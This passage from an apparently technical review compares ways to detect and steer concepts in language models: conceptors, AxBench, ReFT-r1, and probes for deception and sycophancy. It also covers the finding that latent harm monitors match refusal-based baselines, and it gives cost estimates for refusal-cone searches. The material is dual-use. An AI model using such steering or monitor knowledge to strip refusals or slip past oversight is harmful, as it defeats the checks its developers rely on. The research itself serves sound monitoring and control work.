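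The conceptors also kept far more than the concept. Each was computed from 200 sentences, so it could keep at most 200 directions. With an aperture of 10, the conceptors for the Gemma models kept the equivalent of 196 to 198 directions, so they were close to projections onto the whole space spanned by the training sentences' activations.

### Comparing detection and steering directly

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of methods on both detection and steering. It tested two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer and 144 training examples per concept. The detection test included texts that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these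 ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

Methods based on activations, such as the difference in means, were best at detection. For steering, prompting worked best, followed by finetuning (further training of the model's weights). Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive on either task, although *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines.

AxBench also includes the existing method closest to a cone-based detector. Wu and colleagues used gradient descent to train a single vector that makes text about the concept more likely when added, then used the same vector to score inputs. The vector differs from a one-dimensional cone because they didn't train it for ablation or use a retain loss. It wasn't competitive with prompting and finetuning on steering.

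AxBench introduced ReFT-r1, the only activation-based method in its comparison that was competitive on steering. ReFT-r1 trains one vector, r, for both detection and steering. It scores each token by r·x, where x is the token's activation, and sets negative scores to zero. To steer, it averages the highest scores and adds r times that average to the activations. For example, if it averages the top two scores and they are 6 and 4, it adds 5r. Training optimises for both accurate detection and the desired text. Researchers could extend this idea to cones by adding a detection loss on the coordinates, which would penalise basis vectors along which ordinary inputs barely vary.

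Bajwa and Poesio compared two ways of finding a direction, logistic regression and the difference in means, on three behaviours. They either averaged over the tokens, used only the last one, or trained the probe to weight them:

| Behaviour | Best detector on new kinds of data | Correct rankings | Best for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, all tokens | 72% | Difference in means |
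| High-stakes situations | Logistic regression, all tokens | 77% | Difference in means |
| Sycophancy | Difference in means, last token | 88% | Logistic regression, trained weights |

The results for deception and high-stakes situations match the usual pattern. For sycophancy the order reversed, probably because the replies followed a template and differed mainly in their last word, so averaging over all tokens diluted the signal. Bajwa and Poesio didn't steer with the last-token directions, so the steering comparison left out the best sycophancy detector.

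The results in the last column also depend on how steering is measured. The column shows how far a direction shifts the model's own judgement about a transcript, such as whether the assistant in it was deceptive. When Bajwa and Poesio had the model write answers instead and another model grade them, the grades changed little in most cases. In one case, steering with the difference in means for sycophancy made the model less likely to judge a transcript sycophantic, but raised the grade for sycophancy in its own answers from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10. The answers' coherence fell to 4.2 out of 10. The study covers one model, with 24 answers per setting, and no one checked the grader against human ratings.

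Logistic regression and the difference in means can give almost the same direction. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) trained harm probes on 100 examples per class. Changing the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, made no difference to the probes' near-perfect rankings, but with the strongest penalty the probe's cosine with the difference in means was at least 0.999. A developer who chose the strength by accuracy alone would therefore be choosing almost at random between directions that could differ in how well they steer.

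### Costs and benefits in practice

On current evidence, a linear probe is a better choice than a cone for detection. A developer can fit one to a few hundred labelled examples, and running it takes one dot product per token. It doesn't change the activations, so it has no side effects. For harmful requests, a developer should also compare the probe with a baseline based on the model's own behaviour, such as the probability that its answer begins like a refusal. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors* concludes that monitors that read activations do no better than this baseline at the same false-alarm rate.

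A cone is more useful for control. It provides many directions that change the same behaviour, from which a developer can choose the one that does least damage on a particular task. The retain loss also helps to limit side effects. The price is more preparation and much more computation. The data in this table are those used in individual studies, and the storage is calculated for Gemma 2 9B at four bytes per number:

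| Tool | Data | Computation | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 144 examples per concept (AxBench) | One forward run per example | 14 KB |
| Conceptor | 100 pairs of sentences | The same, plus about 30 seconds | 51 MB |
| Five-dimensional cone | 2,368 instructions with target outputs | Hours of forward and backward runs | 72 KB |

Winninger estimates that a refusal-cone search on a model with 8 billion parameters takes roughly 10¹⁸ operations, or hours on a laptop with a powerful graphics card. This assumes 1,000 steps with 64 texts of about 1,000 tokens each. Using short factual statements of 50 tokens would cut the computation about twentyfold.

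Winninger's own method takes seconds once the activations are available. It trains a non-linear classifier on labelled activations and finds the directions along which its predictions change most. But these directions don't form a cone. When Winninger steered Qwen3 8B with the five main ones, only the first reliably caused refusals. The second caused some before the output broke down, and the others had little or no effect.
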